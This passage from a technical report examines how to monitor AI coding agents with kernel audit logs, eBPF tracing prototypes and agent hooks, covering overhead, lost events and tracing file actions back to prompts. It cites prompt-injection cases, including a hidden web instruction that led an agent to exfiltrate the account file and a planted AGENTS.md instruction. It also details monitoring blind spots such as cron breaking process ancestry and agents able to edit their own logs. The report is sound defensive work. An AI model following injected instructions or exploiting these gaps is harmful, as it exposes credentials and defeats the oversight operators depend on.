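auditd's result fits the kernel's default setting, which makes a process wait when the audit queue is full. With the wait set to zero, as Auditbeat does by default, the same load would probably have caused lost events and less slowdown. The researchers didn't report a test of that setting.

Sekar and colleagues warn that operators may turn logging off at busy times if it slows their programs too much. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a paper on tracing Android phones, treats event loss as a correctness problem rather than a performance problem, because one missing network connection can break the chain from a suspicious file to its destination. For web-03, making programs wait seems better than losing records as long as the rules are narrow, because a short delay does less harm than a missing record of who opened credentials.env.

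In a 2015 post to the Linux-audit mailing list, *Linux audit performance impact*, Viswanath reported that turning on auditing cut a machine's rate of open and close calls from 200,000 to 3,000 a second. The average time per call therefore rose from 5 to about 333 microseconds. The machine had one processor and an old kernel, 2.6.32, and the test program did nothing but open and close files. The auditd process was in a sleep state for most of the test, so a shortage of processor time doesn't fully explain the result.

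The newest loss figures are worse, but they come from a modified auditd. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested QuickLog2, which adds a cryptographic check to auditd's records to make later changes detectable. They ran each benchmark with 16 threads on a virtual machine with 36 logical processor cores. QuickLog2 lost about 31% of the log data while compiling the Linux kernel and 90 to 98% in the other six benchmarks.

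Zhao and colleagues blame auditd, which they say discards records under load. They also explain that the cryptographic step delays records in the kernel, so auditd cannot write them out. Since they did not test an unmodified auditd, their results don't separate these two causes. Sekar and colleagues did test an unmodified auditd, but only with single-threaded benchmarks. How many records an unmodified auditd loses during a parallel build on a large server is still unknown.

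### From three minutes to a day

A three-minute run of Postmark produced 26 GB of auditd logs. For a server that makes audited calls at a tenth of that rate all day, the volume would be:

```
26 GB / 3 minutes           = 8.67 GB per minute
8.67 GB x 1,440 minutes     = 12,480 GB per day
12,480 GB / 10              = 1,248 GB per day, or about 1.25 TB
```

Sekar and colleagues give a lower estimate, over 400 GB a day, because they start from sysdig's 9 GB instead of auditd's 26 GB. They assumed the figure of a tenth rather than measuring it on a real server.

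auditd used an average of 850 bytes for each system call in Postmark, so 1.25 TB a day corresponds to about 17,000 logged calls every second. An agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model is unlikely to sustain that rate, but a single build can still produce a lot of data. Compiling the Linux kernel involved 27 million logged calls in the same study. At 850 bytes each, auditd would write about 23 GB for one build.

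Ma, Zhai and colleagues logged 60 kinds of system call on 20 virtual machines for 30 days (*Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, USENIX, 2018). The smallest log reached 60 GB and the largest more than 1,100 GB. The paper also gives an average of 130 GB a day for servers, which cannot be right, because 30 days at that rate would produce 3,900 GB, far more than the largest log.

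### Records still in memory

Sekar and colleagues also measured how far auditd falls behind. They stopped each benchmark at a random moment, noted the length of the log, and counted the records that auditd wrote afterwards. Over ten runs, the average was 79,067 records for Postmark and 87,963 for the script. They estimate that backlogs of this size represent up to about a second of activity. Both averages far exceed the usual queue limit of 8,192 records, so the researchers had presumably raised it. Raising the limit reduces loss but leaves more records in memory.

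Until auditd writes these records, they exist only on the machine where the agent runs. A crash would destroy them, and an intruder with root privileges could too. They are the most recent records, so they may include the step that gave an agent or intruder those privileges.

If a forwarder sends records as soon as auditd writes them, only those still in the kernel's queue are at risk, because the forwarder cannot send them yet. This limits the exposure to about a second in a test as heavy as this one. Narrow rules shorten the queue because fewer records enter it.

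### Why narrow rules cost less

Ma and colleagues divided the overhead of Linux auditing among the kernel's filters, the channel that carries records to auditd, and auditd's writing of those records to disk. The filters added fairly little overhead. Most of it came from the other two parts and depended mainly on the amount of data.

An event that matches no rule never reaches those two resource-intensive stages. The agent-shop rule on web-03 produces no records when another account reads a file, or when the agent loads a library from outside /srv/shop. It also doesn't record the individual reads and writes that both research teams logged.

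Ma and colleagues also found that most of what auditd records is redundant for tracing an attack. They called an entry redundant if removing it didn't change which programs and files an investigator could link together. On five machines over a month, the average log had 107 million entries:

| Kind of entry | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeats a link from the same task, for instance the next piece of a large file | 51% |
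| Repeats a link from an earlier task | 21% |
| Concerns a temporary file that only one process used | 16% |
| Needed | 11% |

A file rule avoids most entries of the first kind. Repeated opens may add nothing to a map of connections, but a security team may want to know how often and when the agent opened credentials.env.

The researchers built a modified kernel, KCAL, that discards redundant entries before they reach auditd. It reduced the logs by about 90% and the slowdown from more than 40% to less than 15%. The reduction in log entries varied widely between programs. KCAL kept 1% of the entries for the text editor Vim but 89% for the shell Bash, because most of Bash's entries record the starting of other programs and KCAL cannot drop those. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, so their logs would probably shrink by less than average.

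No published test appears to compare narrow audit rules with full logging on the same agent task. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports a related result. Its monitor added 240 to 295 nanoseconds to an open or close call that otherwise took 1,318. In the simplest case, finding the file's path took about 70% of the added time, and the monitor skipped that step for processes it wasn't targeting. Linux audit collects the path during the call and checks the rules afterwards, so limiting a rule to one account probably saves less time on other accounts' calls than the monitor saves on processes it isn't targeting.

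To find out how much narrow rules save, an organisation could run the same task in four ways:

1. With auditing off.
2. With auditing on and a rule that never matches during the task.
3. With the narrow rules for the agent.
4. With all 80 system calls logged for every process.

The difference between the first two runs is the fixed overhead of auditing. The third run adds the overhead from the agent's own events, and the fourth shows how much the narrow rules reduce it. For each run, the team would record the completion time, the processor time auditing used, the log size and the `lost` counter. The task should also open a known number of files, so the team can count the missing events as Sekar and colleagues did.

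A model may choose different steps on each run, which would invalidate a comparison between runs. *ActPlane* (2026) avoids this by replaying a recorded agent session with 68 tool actions and 20 shell processes. The same method would work for auditd if the replay keeps the pauses in which the agent waited for the model. Those pauses give auditd time to clear its backlog, so a replay without them would exaggerate the slowdown and the loss of records.

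### How eAudit reduced the cost

Sekar and colleagues built their own collector, also called eAudit, to record the same 80 calls at lower cost. It uses eBPF and runs on ordinary Linux kernels. They measured its overhead as the processor time that the collector used, divided by the processor time of the benchmark itself. The average for the two benchmarks was 4.5%, this time on a desktop processor with 12 cores:

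| Collector | Postmark | Script that starts `echo` |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 4% | 5% |
| sysdig | 65% | 57% |
| Tracee | 270% | 184% |
| Tetragon | 694% | 615% |
| auditd | 900% | 118% |

Tracee, like Tetragon, is a security tool based on eBPF. The overhead figures for tools that lost events are too low, because a tool spends less time on events it drops. In a separate test, Tetragon lost about 90% of the events from the Postmark benchmark. The researchers suggest that its developers may not have intended it for continuous logging of this kind, so the result doesn't show how it performs with a policy that covers only a few files.

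One reason for eAudit's lower cost is its compact format, which takes 17 bytes for an average call in Postmark. The other is that it passes events on in batches. Each processor core collects *p* events before putting them in a shared buffer as one message, and eAudit wakes the program that writes the log only after every *w* messages. If adding a message takes time *t*q and waking the program takes *t*s, the buffering cost per event is:

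```
(tq + ts / w) / p
```

On the 12-core machine, *t*q was about 0.8 microseconds and *t*s about 2.9, so handling every event separately would take 3.7 microseconds per event. With eAudit's defaults, *p* = 100 and *w* = 8, the time falls to about 0.01 microseconds. Larger batches leave more events in memory, so eAudit sends the most important ones, such as program starts, without waiting for a full batch. Its backlog in single-core tests was usually a few hundred events.

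Completion times rose by about 18% on average across the study's seven benchmarks, so the 4.5% figure should not be read as the increase in running time. Without the three benchmarks chosen to push the system to its limit, the average increase was 5.8%. eAudit lost no events in these tests, but Zhao and colleagues later measured losses of up to 4.9% on their larger machine.

Other eBPF tools have similar overhead. In their review of security research, Kostopoulos and colleagues found a median processor overhead of 2.4%, with 10 to 20% for tools attached to heavily used parts of the kernel. In tests of prototypes designed for agents, Bao and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 8%, and Cui and colleagues measured up to 3.5%. These studies used different workloads and recorded different events, so their figures can't be used to rank the tools.

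### How many events agents produce

The best recent data on agents' activity count commands rather than system calls. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied a Harvard computing cluster in July 2026. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. For every 100 computing jobs submitted, agents ran programs that read or edit files 433 times, compared with 15 for people. They also searched whole folders 6.7 times as often per user as people did.

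At 3.53 commands a minute, each command would have to make about 290,000 logged calls to reach the terabyte estimate's rate of 17,000 a second. Printing the first lines of a file makes far fewer calls, but a large build or a search of a huge folder could make more. The true command rate may be higher because the researchers sampled running processes five times a second and missed some short ones. File edits made inside the agent program don't appear as commands.

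*TraceLab* (2026) has a similar limit. It counts tool calls in sessions with Claude and Codex, and finds that running a command is the most common, followed by file operations such as reading and editing. Because one command may open a single file or 20,000, these counts do not show how many files were opened.

No published count of system calls or audit events per hour for a real coding agent appears to be available. A team with the web-03 rules can count its own agent's file events for the day:

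```
ausearch --start today -k agent-shop --raw | grep -c 'type=SYSCALL'
```

The peak event rate matters more than the daily total because the queue fills during bursts. An agent's 50,000 events are easy to record if they are spread over eight hours, but they could fill the queue if they arrive within ten seconds.

### Windows and macOS

There appear to be no published measurements of the overhead of object-access auditing on Windows, or of how many events it loses under load. The nearest research concerns Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), a separate system that passes events to monitoring programs. *Kellect* (2022) presents a faster ETW collector and compares it with existing ones, and one of its tests runs a tool that reads and writes files. *Are we there yet?* (2023) found no earlier evaluation of how much ETW, auditd or sysdig slows other programs, so it set out to measure all three. Its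 reference value for an acceptable collector is an overhead below 3%. The ETW results in these papers would not apply directly to the Security log, where the overhead depends on the audit entries and on how often programs open the files those entries cover.

There also appear to be no published figures on slowdown or dropped events for Endpoint Security on macOS. Elliott's estimate covers how often a normal Mac opens files, not how much recording those events slows it down. The slowdown also depends on the client, since two products that subscribe to the same events may do very different amounts of work on each.

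An organisation can use the same replay method on Windows and macOS. On Windows, it would run the task with and without the audit entries and compare completion times, the number of 4663 events and the growth of the Security log. On a Mac, it would run the task with and without the client and look for gaps in the sequence numbers. Both tests should include the largest build or folder search the agent is likely to run.

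## Experiments on tracing file events back to an agent

An audit record identifies the account and process that acted on a file, but not the instruction that led to the action. Process ancestry can link the action to the agent program, but not if the action comes from an unrelated process that later uses a file the agent wrote.

AgentSight (August 2025), Agent-Warden (September 2026) and AgentLoupe (October 2026) are Linux research prototypes for tracing file events back to an agent. They use eBPF to observe processes and files from inside the kernel, so the agent program needs no changes.

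### A script that runs an hour later

Suppose that an engineer asks the agent on web-03 for a report on how much disk space the shop's folders use. The agent does the job with a scheduled script:

1. At 14:00, the model returns a tool call with the text of a script and the path `/srv/shop/report.sh`.
2. The agent's editing tool writes the script to that path.
3. The agent runs `crontab`, which adds the script to agent-deploy's table of scheduled jobs. The system's scheduler, cron, reads the new table within a minute.
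4. At 15:00, cron starts a shell, which runs the script.
5. The script writes its results to `/srv/shop/sizes.txt`.

An analyst who wants to know where sizes.txt came from finds a shell whose parent is cron, not the agent.

### AgentSight: matching on ancestry, timing and arguments

An agent usually connects to its model over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt this traffic, so it can copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption. Other probes report program starts, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks the agent's process tree and passes on only events from that tree.

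A program outside the kernel then matches model responses with system events. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came after a response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command from the response appears in the system call. AgentSight sends the matched trace to a second language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the task.

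In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to read the system's account file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the sequence as a probable attack. Everything in this test happened within the agent's own process tree.

On web-03, AgentSight would link the writing of report.sh to the model's response on all three signals. It could not do the same for the events at 15:00, because the shell that cron starts is not a descendant of the agent and the kernel filter discards its events. The script's path would still match the text of the model's response, but the matching program never receives the event. Even if it did, the one-hour gap would be far outside the time window.

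### Agent-Warden: passing a mark by four rules

Cui and colleagues don't read model traffic at all. Agent-Warden starts with a mark on the agent's process and passes it on by these rules:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| A marked process starts a child | The child gets the mark and keeps it if it loads another program |
| A marked process writes data to a file | The file gets the mark |
| An unmarked process reads data from a marked file | The process gets the mark |
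| A marked process ends | Its parent gets the mark |

A file's mark is attached to its inode, so the mark survives a rename. Agent-Warden applies the rules only after an operation succeeds, and a read or write must have transferred some data. The last rule keeps short-lived helper programs linked to the process that started them, even if that process never used their output.

Cui and colleagues express the rules as one equation. The row vector τ has an entry for every process and file, which is 1 if it has the mark and 0 if not. Each event gives a matrix *C* with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination:

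```
τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ ( τ(t) ⊗ C(t) )
```

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition, and ∨ is "or". For an event from source *i* to destination *j*, only one entry can change:

```
new τj = old τj or old τi
```

The destination gets the mark if the source already had it. Leaving out cron and its job table, the example gives:

```
                              agent  report.sh  shell  sizes.txt
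Start                           1        0        0        0
Agent writes report.sh          1        1        0        0
Shell reads report.sh           1        1        1        0
Shell writes sizes.txt          1        1        1        1
```

The order matters. If the shell had written sizes.txt before it read report.sh, that write would not have passed on a mark.

Agent-Warden therefore keeps the link to the agent at 15:00, but not to the prompt. A mark of 1 doesn't show which of several agents is responsible, so the analyst finds the agent by following a graph that Agent-Warden builds outside the kernel from the individual events.

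The mark on report.sh lasts only while the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory. If the server restarts between 14:00 and 15:00, or runs short of memory and drops the inode, Agent-Warden loses the link. Its rules also don't cover data that programs exchange through pipes, network connections, mapped memory or io_uring.

### AgentLoupe: a label for each prompt

Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe reads decrypted model traffic, as AgentSight does, and passes labels through files, as Agent-Warden does. Its kernel program searches the traffic for keywords that identify messages to or from a model. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives the sending thread a new number. For example, the engineer's request might get the number 42.

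Child processes inherit the number. Writing to a file stores the number on the file's inode, and a process that later opens or executes the file receives that number. Sending data through a socket (one end of a network connection) stores the number with the socket, and a process that receives the data also receives the number. Every event that AgentLoupe records includes the current number, so the analyst can retrieve everything connected with prompt 42 in one search.

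The whole example then looks like this in the three prototypes, working from their published designs:

| Step | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model returns the script | Records the text | – | Records the text under 42 |
| Agent writes report.sh | Matches the write with the response | Marks the file | Stores 42 on the file |
| Agent schedules the script | Matches the command with the response | Marks the job table | Stores 42 on the job table |
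| Cron's shell runs the script | Link lost | Marks the shell | Gives the shell 42 |
| Script writes sizes.txt | Link lost | Marks the file; the graph leads to the agent | Stores 42; the number leads to the prompt |

AgentLoupe's link depends on recognising the prompt. If the probes miss the traffic or the keywords don't match, AgentLoupe has no new number for the agent's later actions. Bao and colleagues write that labels don't decay with time, but AgentLoupe keeps them in eBPF maps (tables in the kernel's memory), so a restart would presumably erase any that hadn't been saved.

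### Evidence that the links work

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden with a scenario much like the example. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent monitoring script then read it. They ran this 30 times for each combination of two storage methods and two processor types, and inspected the resulting graphs by hand. All 120 runs produced the expected links. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, did not connect the later read with the agent.

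The 120 runs all repeated one prepared scenario, so they show that Agent-Warden applies its rules reliably but don't show whether those rules give the right answer in other scenarios. Cui and colleagues also report that a delayed read was still linked to the agent, but it happened only tens of seconds after the agent had finished, so it doesn't show whether the link would last an hour.

Bao and colleagues present two case studies. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job that later opened a network connection. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and linked the connection to the request that led to the job. In the second, one agent session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that agents read, and a later session followed the instruction after an ordinary request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

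A language model then analysed both cases and rated its confidence at 0.95 for the scheduled job and 0.90 for the planted instruction. These ratings don't measure how often AgentLoupe is right, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured its rates of false and missed links.

They also conclude that AgentSight would fail in both cases. The reasoning is sound for the design that Zheng and colleagues published, but the conclusion appears to rest on that design rather than on a test. Bao and colleagues leave comparing tools on such cases in the same environment to future work. Nobody outside the team seems to have compared the two tools.

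### Overhead of the three prototypes

Bao and colleagues did run AgentSight beside AgentLoupe to measure overhead. They gave Claude Code three tasks on a four-core server and averaged the completion times of five runs. Zheng and colleagues had measured AgentSight on similar tasks, with three runs each:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without label passing | AgentLoupe |
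|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Write a program | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compile source code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure would mean that monitoring made compilation faster, which is implausible, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance. Neither team reports how much its results varied between runs.

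Passing labels adds the most overhead relative to running time in compilation, at almost 8 percentage points. Bao and colleagues describe compilation as the task that minimises this overhead, which is true in seconds, since label passing added 1.8 seconds there and nearly 5 in each of the other tasks. But compilation took only 23 seconds without monitoring. An agent that spends hours building software would have long stretches in which it spent little time waiting for a model, so less of the overhead would be hidden.

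Cui and colleagues used a synthetic workload with no model in it. It repeated a cycle of starting programs, reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times, and they measured 90 rounds:

| Processor | Marks in a shared table | Marks attached to kernel objects |
|---|---|---|
| AMD 9950X (x86-64) | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 1.1% ± 1.4 |
| Phytium FT-D2000/4 (ARM64) | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.5% ± 0.4 |

On the AMD processor, the variation between rounds was larger than the average overhead. The shared table also works on older kernels, while marks attached to kernel objects disappear with the process or inode, so they need no separate cleanup.

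These results don't show that Agent-Warden is cheaper than AgentLoupe, which does more because it also reads model traffic and follows network connections.

### Marks that spread too far

Every tool that passes marks through files risks marking activity that the agent didn't cause. Suppose a backup program on web-03 reads the thousands of files in /srv/shop at midnight. One of them is report.sh, so the program gets the agent's mark and passes it to the backup archive. The archive contains the agent's script, but the agent had nothing to do with the backup. AgentLoupe passes its label when a process opens a file, so a program would get the label even if it opened report.sh without reading it.

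Long-running programs make this worse. *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks across company networks, explains that a tracker has to treat each input to such a program as a possible cause of everything it does afterwards. Under Agent-Warden's rules, for example, the scheduler cron gets the mark when it reads the agent's job table, and would get it again when the marked shell ends. Every job cron starts afterwards inherits the mark, including the company's midnight backup and any clean-up scripts the administrators have scheduled. Much of the server's routine activity could then appear to come from the agent. Cui and colleagues' tests don't include a scheduler that also runs other people's jobs.

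AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels in several ways. It gives each independent prompt a new number and records a link to the old number instead of merging the two. It doesn't replace a newer label with an older one, and it blocks and logs label transfers between sessions. Administrators can also set labels to expire.

These limits may not solve the problem with cron, because cron never sends a prompt, so it never gets a new number. If it takes the number 42 from the job table, its later jobs would inherit 42 until that number is replaced or expires. A tool could exempt cron from taking labels. The shell would still pick up 42 when it opens report.sh, but the tool would lose the link for any job whose whole command is in the job table.

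Security researchers call this problem dependency explosion and have worked on it for years. *SPARSE* (2024) describes an attack in which tracing back from one suspicious event produced a graph of about 200,000 links. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports graphs with more than a million links, and attributes them partly to the size of audit logs and partly to simple rules such as linking every parent with its children.

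The known remedies can remove the very link that an agent audit needs:

- Removing old marks. *Marlin* (2024), a system for detecting attacks, removes a mark after a set time or a set number of steps. With a limit of 30 minutes, it would remove the mark on report.sh before cron ran the script.
- Preferring links by descent. *HOLMES* (2018), another detection system, gives more weight to a link between a process and its descendants than to one that arises because a program happened to read a marked file. This would reduce the false link to the backup program, but it could also play down the true link between the agent and cron's shell.

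The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concluded that existing approaches only mitigate the problem and that collecting finer-grained data is the more fundamental solution. For agents, this would mean recording which data a process used, not just which files it opened.

*ActPlane*, a system that enforces rules on agents and has the same first author as AgentSight, has the same weakness. Its labels accumulate as data moves between processes and files, and the paper proposes starting a fresh process to clear inherited labels. However, *ActPlane* does report a test on 190 recorded sequences of agent actions with known right answers. The system detected 77% of the 114 sequences that broke a rule and wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 that complied. Three methods that work at the level of prompts or tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of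 the violations.

These figures don't measure the accuracy of ActPlane's labels. Of the 18 wrong interventions, 17 happened because a language model had written a rule too broadly. A test of AgentLoupe could still use the same kind of material, with a list of which prompt actually led to each file event. That list would make false and missing links easy to count.

### Reading decrypted prompts

AgentSight and AgentLoupe connect file events with prompts by copying text that the agent's connection was meant to keep private. In the documentation for AgentSight 1.0.29, Zheng and colleagues warn that the captured data can include prompts, responses, file paths and web request headers, and advise treating it as sensitive. Headers often contain the key that identifies a customer to the model provider, and prompts may contain source code, customer records or a developer's private questions.

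Tools that record model traffic from within an application usually let its operator choose whether to record prompts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, part of a widely used standard for monitoring data, requires every tool that can capture prompts to offer a way to turn the capture off, partly for data privacy. The traces described in NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content* omit prompt and response text by default. A probe at the encryption library works without the application's cooperation, so turning off prompt capture in the agent does not affect it.

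Storing these recordings therefore needs as much care as capturing them. By default, AgentSight's `record` command saves its database in the current folder, which may well be the agent's project folder. An administrator should move the database somewhere the agent's account cannot read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends logging selectively and restricting access to the logs. With AgentLoupe, an organisation could send the prompt numbers and file events to the SIEM and keep the text in a separate store that only a few investigators can open.

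Both prototypes also send traces to another language model for analysis. If an outside company runs that model, the prompts leave the organisation a second time. The analysing model may also read the hidden instructions that misled the agent, so its verdict shouldn't be the only basis for closing a case.

Agent-Warden avoids these problems because it never reads the prompts, so it is the better choice where an organisation only needs to know that an agent was involved.

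Access to decrypted traffic is also technically fragile. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside each program. AgentSight cannot read the Cursor editor's model traffic with eBPF, so it uses Cursor's own session files, which have the same weaknesses as other agent-side logs.

### What existing audit events can do

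An analyst can recover much of the link in the example from ordinary audit events. The existing rules on web-03 record every program that agent-deploy starts and every file it opens in /srv/shop. Cron runs jobs from agent-deploy's table under that account, so the rules also cover the 15:00 script. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid* (2023) lists cron among the programs that should set the audit login ID, so the job's login ID is normally agent-deploy's too.

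Ancestry alone still ends at cron. To continue, the analyst follows the file. The event for sizes.txt gives the number of the process that wrote it, and the start event for that process gives the script's name. She then searches for earlier uses of the script:

```
ausearch --start today -f report.sh -i
```

The results should include the agent program opening report.sh for writing at 14:00 and cron's shell opening it at 15:00. This rule, placed with the others, would also record changes to the job tables:

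```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/var/spool/cron -F perm=wa -F key=cron-change
```

The method also works on a shared account if the rules cover it, because the write event records the agent program's name. It takes one search per file in the chain, which is practical for one script but not for a project with hundreds of generated files. The audit event also shows only that the program opened the file for writing, whereas Agent-Warden checks that a write transferred data.

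To find the prompt, the analyst needs the agent-side log. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes session files that record each tool call with an identifier and its arguments, and each result with a timestamp. She could search these files for a call made shortly before 14:00 that contains the path of report.sh. This is AgentSight's matching done by hand. It doesn't require decrypted traffic, but it relies on files that the agent may be able to change.

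On a Mac, an analyst can run the same search if an Endpoint Security client stores process starts and file events. The parent process ID identifies only the system's scheduler, so the analyst again has to match the script's path in the earlier write event to its path in the later open event.

When a program creates a scheduled task, Windows can record event 4698 with the task's definition. The event now also identifies the process that requested the task, according to *New security capabilities in Event Tracing for Windows* (Jose_Sua, 2023), a post on Microsoft's IT blog. In the post's example, the event's header lists process 756, a Windows security process that only logged the event. The event data list the process that requested the task, 712, and its parent, 1404. Event 4688 shows that process 712 was the task-scheduling program and that a command shell had started it.

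For an agent, the analyst would follow the same numbers back to the agent program, then search for later process starts that match the task's command. Microsoft dates the equivalent fields in event 4699, which records a task's deletion, to Windows 10 version 1903. A reader of the blog post found no event 4698 on Windows 11, and Jose_Sua replied that an administrator first has to turn on a policy:

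```
auditpol /set /subcategory:"Other Object Access Events" /success:enable /failure:enable
```

Event 4698 helps only if the agent creates a new task. If the agent rewrites a script that an existing task runs, the analyst needs a file event for that change, which requires an audit entry on the script's folder.

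## Agents' own logs compared with kernel records in deployments

Most public reports on agents in everyday use come from companies that sell monitoring software, and few include kernel records. The most detailed, *13 million tool calls* by the SIEM vendor Elastic, covers the company's own developers, who use the coding agent Cursor.

### How hooks log an agent's actions

A hook is a point at which the agent program runs a command chosen by an administrator. In Cursor, a hook on a shell command works in these steps:

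1. The model asks to run a command.
2. Cursor starts the hook program and passes it a description of the call in JSON.
3. The hook program replies that Cursor should allow the call, deny it or ask the user, and writes the details to a log.
4. If the reply was "allow", Cursor runs the command.
5. Cursor can then start the hook program again to log the result.

Elastic's hook program always allows the call and replies before writing to the log, so that a logging fault can't delay the developer. If the program crashes, Cursor by default proceeds with the action without a log entry.

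SafeDep's open-source tool *Gryph* uses hooks to record the files that an agent's tools read and write and the commands they run. It works with Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and several other agents, and stores its records by session in a database on the developer's computer. One sample session contains 111 files read, 73 files written and 51 commands. Gryph can show which lines of a file an edit changed, which the kernel's record of config.yaml could not. A team can export the records to a SIEM.

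Prempti can refuse a call as well as log it. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, the Falco team introduced Prempti in May 2026 as an experimental project. Its hook sends each tool call to Falco, which checks the call against rules and returns a verdict. This rule would stop the agent on web-03 from reading the password file:

```
- rule: Deny credentials file
  desc: Block tool calls that name the shop's password file
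  condition: >
    tool.file_path endswith "credentials.env"
    or tool.input_command contains "credentials.env"
  output: Falco blocked access to a credentials file
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

The first condition covers the agent's built-in file tools, and the second covers shell commands. Prempti's monitor mode logs matching calls without blocking them, which is a sensible way to test a new rule. At launch, Prempti supported only Claude Code.

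In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso explains that Prempti intercepts calls as the agent declares them, not the system calls that follow. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records those two commands but not the files the program opens. Grasso recommends Falco's kernel monitoring for that level of detail.

Hooks supply the session, the tool and the full command, which help to explain an action. An analyst may need that explanation, because Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that its detection software does not distinguish some coding-agent activity on Windows from an intruder's. The analyst can also use the session number to find the prompt in the agent's own files. Elastic chose not to collect prompts, model responses or file contents, and told its developers so before the rollout.

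### Elastic's experience with Cursor

In the two months after a rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. There were fewer tool calls than events, because one shell command can trigger a hook before it runs, another when it finishes and a third that runs after any successful tool call.

Elastic's team was surprised to find that agents' file reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Agents also often read .env files. A typical machine had about four reads of credentials files a day, so Elastic suggests investigating twenty such reads in an hour outside the project folder.

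Some failures produced no error message. Cursor loads its hook settings only at startup, so Elastic's management software reported a successful installation on machines that sent no data until someone restarted Cursor. Hooks also never ran if the script's path contained a space. On Linux workstations, Elastic distributed the hooks through its company Cursor account, which doesn't cover developers who log in with personal accounts.

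A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac the developer can edit the log before the forwarder sends it. Elastic therefore looks for machines that are active but send no hook events. It recommends using osquery to find out where the agent is installed. Kernel records of program starts could serve the same purpose. Elastic doesn't report comparing its hook events with kernel records, so readers can't tell from its figures how many actions the hooks missed.

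Even this much monitoring seems unusual. After the Hugging Face incident, SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that tools for observing agents in real time were not yet standard practice, even at companies that build agents.

### Recognising an agent by its process

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, examined three coding agents at the level of system calls. Both work for Sysdig, the security company whose founders created Falco. The agents looked different to the kernel:

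| Agent | Program that the kernel records | What a rule has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A copy of Bun, which runs JavaScript, in a folder that depends on the installation | The path of that folder |
| Gemini CLI | The computer's shared Node.js interpreter | The interpreter and the script's name in the command line |
| Codex CLI | Its own executable | The path of the executable |

A rule for the program `node` would select every other Node.js program on the computer along with Gemini CLI. A Falco condition for all three agents, with invented paths, could be:

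```
- macro: started_by_agent
  condition: >
    proc.aexepath startswith /home/dev/.local/share/claude/
    or proc.acmdline contains "node /usr/bin/gemini"
    or proc.aexepath endswith /bin/codex
```

The fields `proc.aexepath` and `proc.acmdline` search all of a process's ancestors, so the condition matches a `cat` that an agent started. It doesn't match the agent program itself, so the rule also needs the same tests on `proc.exepath` and `proc.cmdline` to catch the agent's own file access. An update that moves the program to another folder would break the rule, so the team should test the rule after each update.

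Sysdig offers its customers four kinds of rule based on this identification. One raises an alert when an agent reads a sensitive file, and another when an unrelated process opens an agent's settings folder, which holds access tokens. The other two detect the installation of an agent and the use of command-line options that switch off its safeguards.

A setup guide by codeshrew, an individual user, avoids the problem of identifying an agent's processes by applying Falco rules to every process. As a result, Falco also raises alerts about people's work. Running the agent under a separate account avoids both problems.

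### Seven processes for each logged action

When Sysdig launched its AI Defense product on 4 November 2026, it said that the kernel records about seven processes for every action that an agent writes in its log. The announcement attributes this figure to "early insight" from the product, but doesn't give the number of sessions, the agents or operating systems involved, or the counting method. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* repeats the figure without these details, so it isn't independent confirmation.

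Sysdig's average of seven processes per logged action is hard to interpret without knowing which actions were counted. If Sysdig counted only shell commands, each command started seven processes on average. If it also counted file reads, and agents read four files for every shell command, as at Elastic, the average would imply 35 processes for every five actions. All 35 would come from the shell command if the agents' built-in tools read files without starting a process.

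The number of log entries can also differ from the number of actions. Gryph's sample output lists many tool calls twice with different event numbers, probably because a hook ran before and after each call. Dividing the kernel's count by entries instead of calls would halve the ratio for those calls. Each hook also starts its own process, which adds to the kernel's count and raises the ratio unless someone subtracts those processes.

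Hernández and Lo Prete describe one captured session in which an agent ran five shell commands in ten seconds and the kernel recorded 64 `execve` events, or about 13 per command. This number is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of seven, because one process can make several `execve` calls. Both figures come from the same company.

No independent measurement of the ratio appears to exist. Both figures are plausible, since a single shell command often starts several programs. But the figures count processes, not file accesses, so they don't show how much of an agent's file activity is missing from its log.

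An organisation could measure this on its own machines by counting the files the kernel recorded for each completed tool call, excluding those opened by the hook program.

### Joining the two records

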